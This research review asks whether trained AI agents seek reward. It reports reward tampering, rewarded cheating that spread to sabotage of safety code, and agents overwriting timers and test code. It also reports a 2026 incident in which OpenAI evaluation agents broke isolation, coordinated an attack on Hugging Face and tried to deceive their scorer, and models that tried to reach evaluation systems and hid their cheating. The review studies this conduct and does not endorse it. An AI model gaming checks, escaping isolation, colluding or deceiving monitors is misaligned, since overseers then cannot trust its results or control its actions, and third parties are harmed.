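Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, tested whether a model that learns to cheat in small ways will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, starting with flattery, and then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. In about 33,000 trials, the models rewrote that code less than 0.2% of the time. Turner later counted this as support for the view that trained systems don't care much about reward, whereas Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence that current models are capable of weak forms of tampering. The result fits both readings, since the models tampered without being directly trained to, but very rarely.

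In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, moved from artificial tasks to coding environments that the company used in real training. They taught a model about some ways to cheat, then trained it in environments where they knew that cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In one, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

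The sabotage didn't help the model earn reward, so a drive for reward doesn't readily explain it. The effect of the instructions suggests that the model had learned something about what behaviour was expected of it. Rewarded cheating is therefore a serious problem, but quite different from the problem the paperclip agent poses.

Researchers call many of these behaviours "reward hacking", which can make the evidence look more conclusive than it is. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, distinguishes gaming a task from exploiting the reward that a model was trained on. One dataset includes a prompt for a haiku that will be scored partly on the number of nature words, and its example of a reward hack is a poem made up mostly of "tree" and "leaf". Such a test shows how a model responds to a scoring rule in its instructions, but it doesn't show that the model pursues the reward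 from its own training.

Turner argues in a later post that nearly all the observed cases are of this kind, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A commenter offers a harder case, in which an AI was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. This is reward tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it corrupts the reward function's input. Trained systems have therefore tampered in this sense, but it remains unproven that they did it for the sake of reward.

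A model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. If a model writes that an action will get "higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It may also need a high score for some other purpose, or value reward itself.

Another commenter suggests a position between the two sides: models such as OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, but their idea of the task is closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended. They sometimes tamper with test code in ways that training never directly rewarded. The commenter doubts that o3 would rewrite its own reward if it could, but expects the tendency to become dangerous if it keeps growing. This view seems to fit the evidence better than the view that models purely maximise reward or that they merely repeat rewarded tricks.

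### Agents that studied their scorer

The most striking evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

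Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce passing answers. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for a general way to deceive it. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

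This behaviour resembles Cohen's account much more closely than the behaviour in the earlier experiments does. The agents formed hypotheses about what determined their scores, ran experiments and acted on their predictions. Like a planner with a faulty model, they rejected a plan because they wrongly predicted it would fail.

Other details fit a reward maximiser less well. Some agents joined experiments that risked their own pass but would provide information for the group. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The score also came from an evaluation, and may not match the reward in any training run. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so their account of motives is provisional.

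According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the agents' behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. If training had often rewarded agents for probing a scorer, then in the incident they would have been repeating a learned habit on a large scale. If it hadn't, they must have generalised from something else, which would be stronger evidence for Cohen's side.

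Similar behaviour is common on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026. One model tried to gain access to the institute's evaluation systems over the internet. A mistake had made the model's task impossible, as at OpenAI. The models rarely admitted to cheating, and the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

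METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. A list of known incidents can't show how often agents do this.

Agents may go to such lengths without a huge reward because the tasks are impossible. In the paperclip calculation, tampering is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds C/(γH), where C is the value of honest work and H is the reward from tampering. If a task can't be done honestly, C is 0, so an agent that cares only about passing gains from any plan with some chance of success, even if H is just 1. Making the task solvable, or giving credit for reporting that it is impossible, would raise C and remove much of this incentive.

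### Whether the size of the reward matters

Unlike all these systems, the paperclip agent accepts worse odds when the reward is larger. To test a trained system for this, researchers could offer it the same opportunity to tamper, with the same chance of success, while raising the possible reward from 1 to 100 and then to a million. They would also need to penalize failure. If the system behaved like the paperclip agent, it would accept lower chances of success as the reward grew.

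None of the experiments above did this. Africa and Ting capped reward at 1, and the agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to earn a pass, which can't be made larger. Many rewards for coding tasks also depend only on whether a program passes its tests. A commenter on Turner's later post wonders whether models would learn to maximise reward if it could take any value.

Common training methods also weaken the effect of reward size. Africa and Ting capped the size of gradients, a standard precaution called gradient clipping. Once a reward is large enough for the gradient to reach that cap, a larger reward doesn't change the network any more. Clipping rewards, as DQN did, has a similar effect. A network trained in these ways learns little about the difference between a large reward and an enormous one.

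The closest thing to an inflated reward in a trained agent is probably the Ant run from *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, where the predicted return was impossibly high. But that experiment didn't test whether the robot would accept worse odds for a larger reward.

A system could also acquire the planner's incentive without learning it from rewards. Turner expects it would be easy to get a language model to prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Someone could also have a language model agent estimate the probability and reward of each plan, then carry out the plan with the highest product of the two. The agent would then be a planner in Holtman's sense, and a large enough reward estimate could outweigh everything else.
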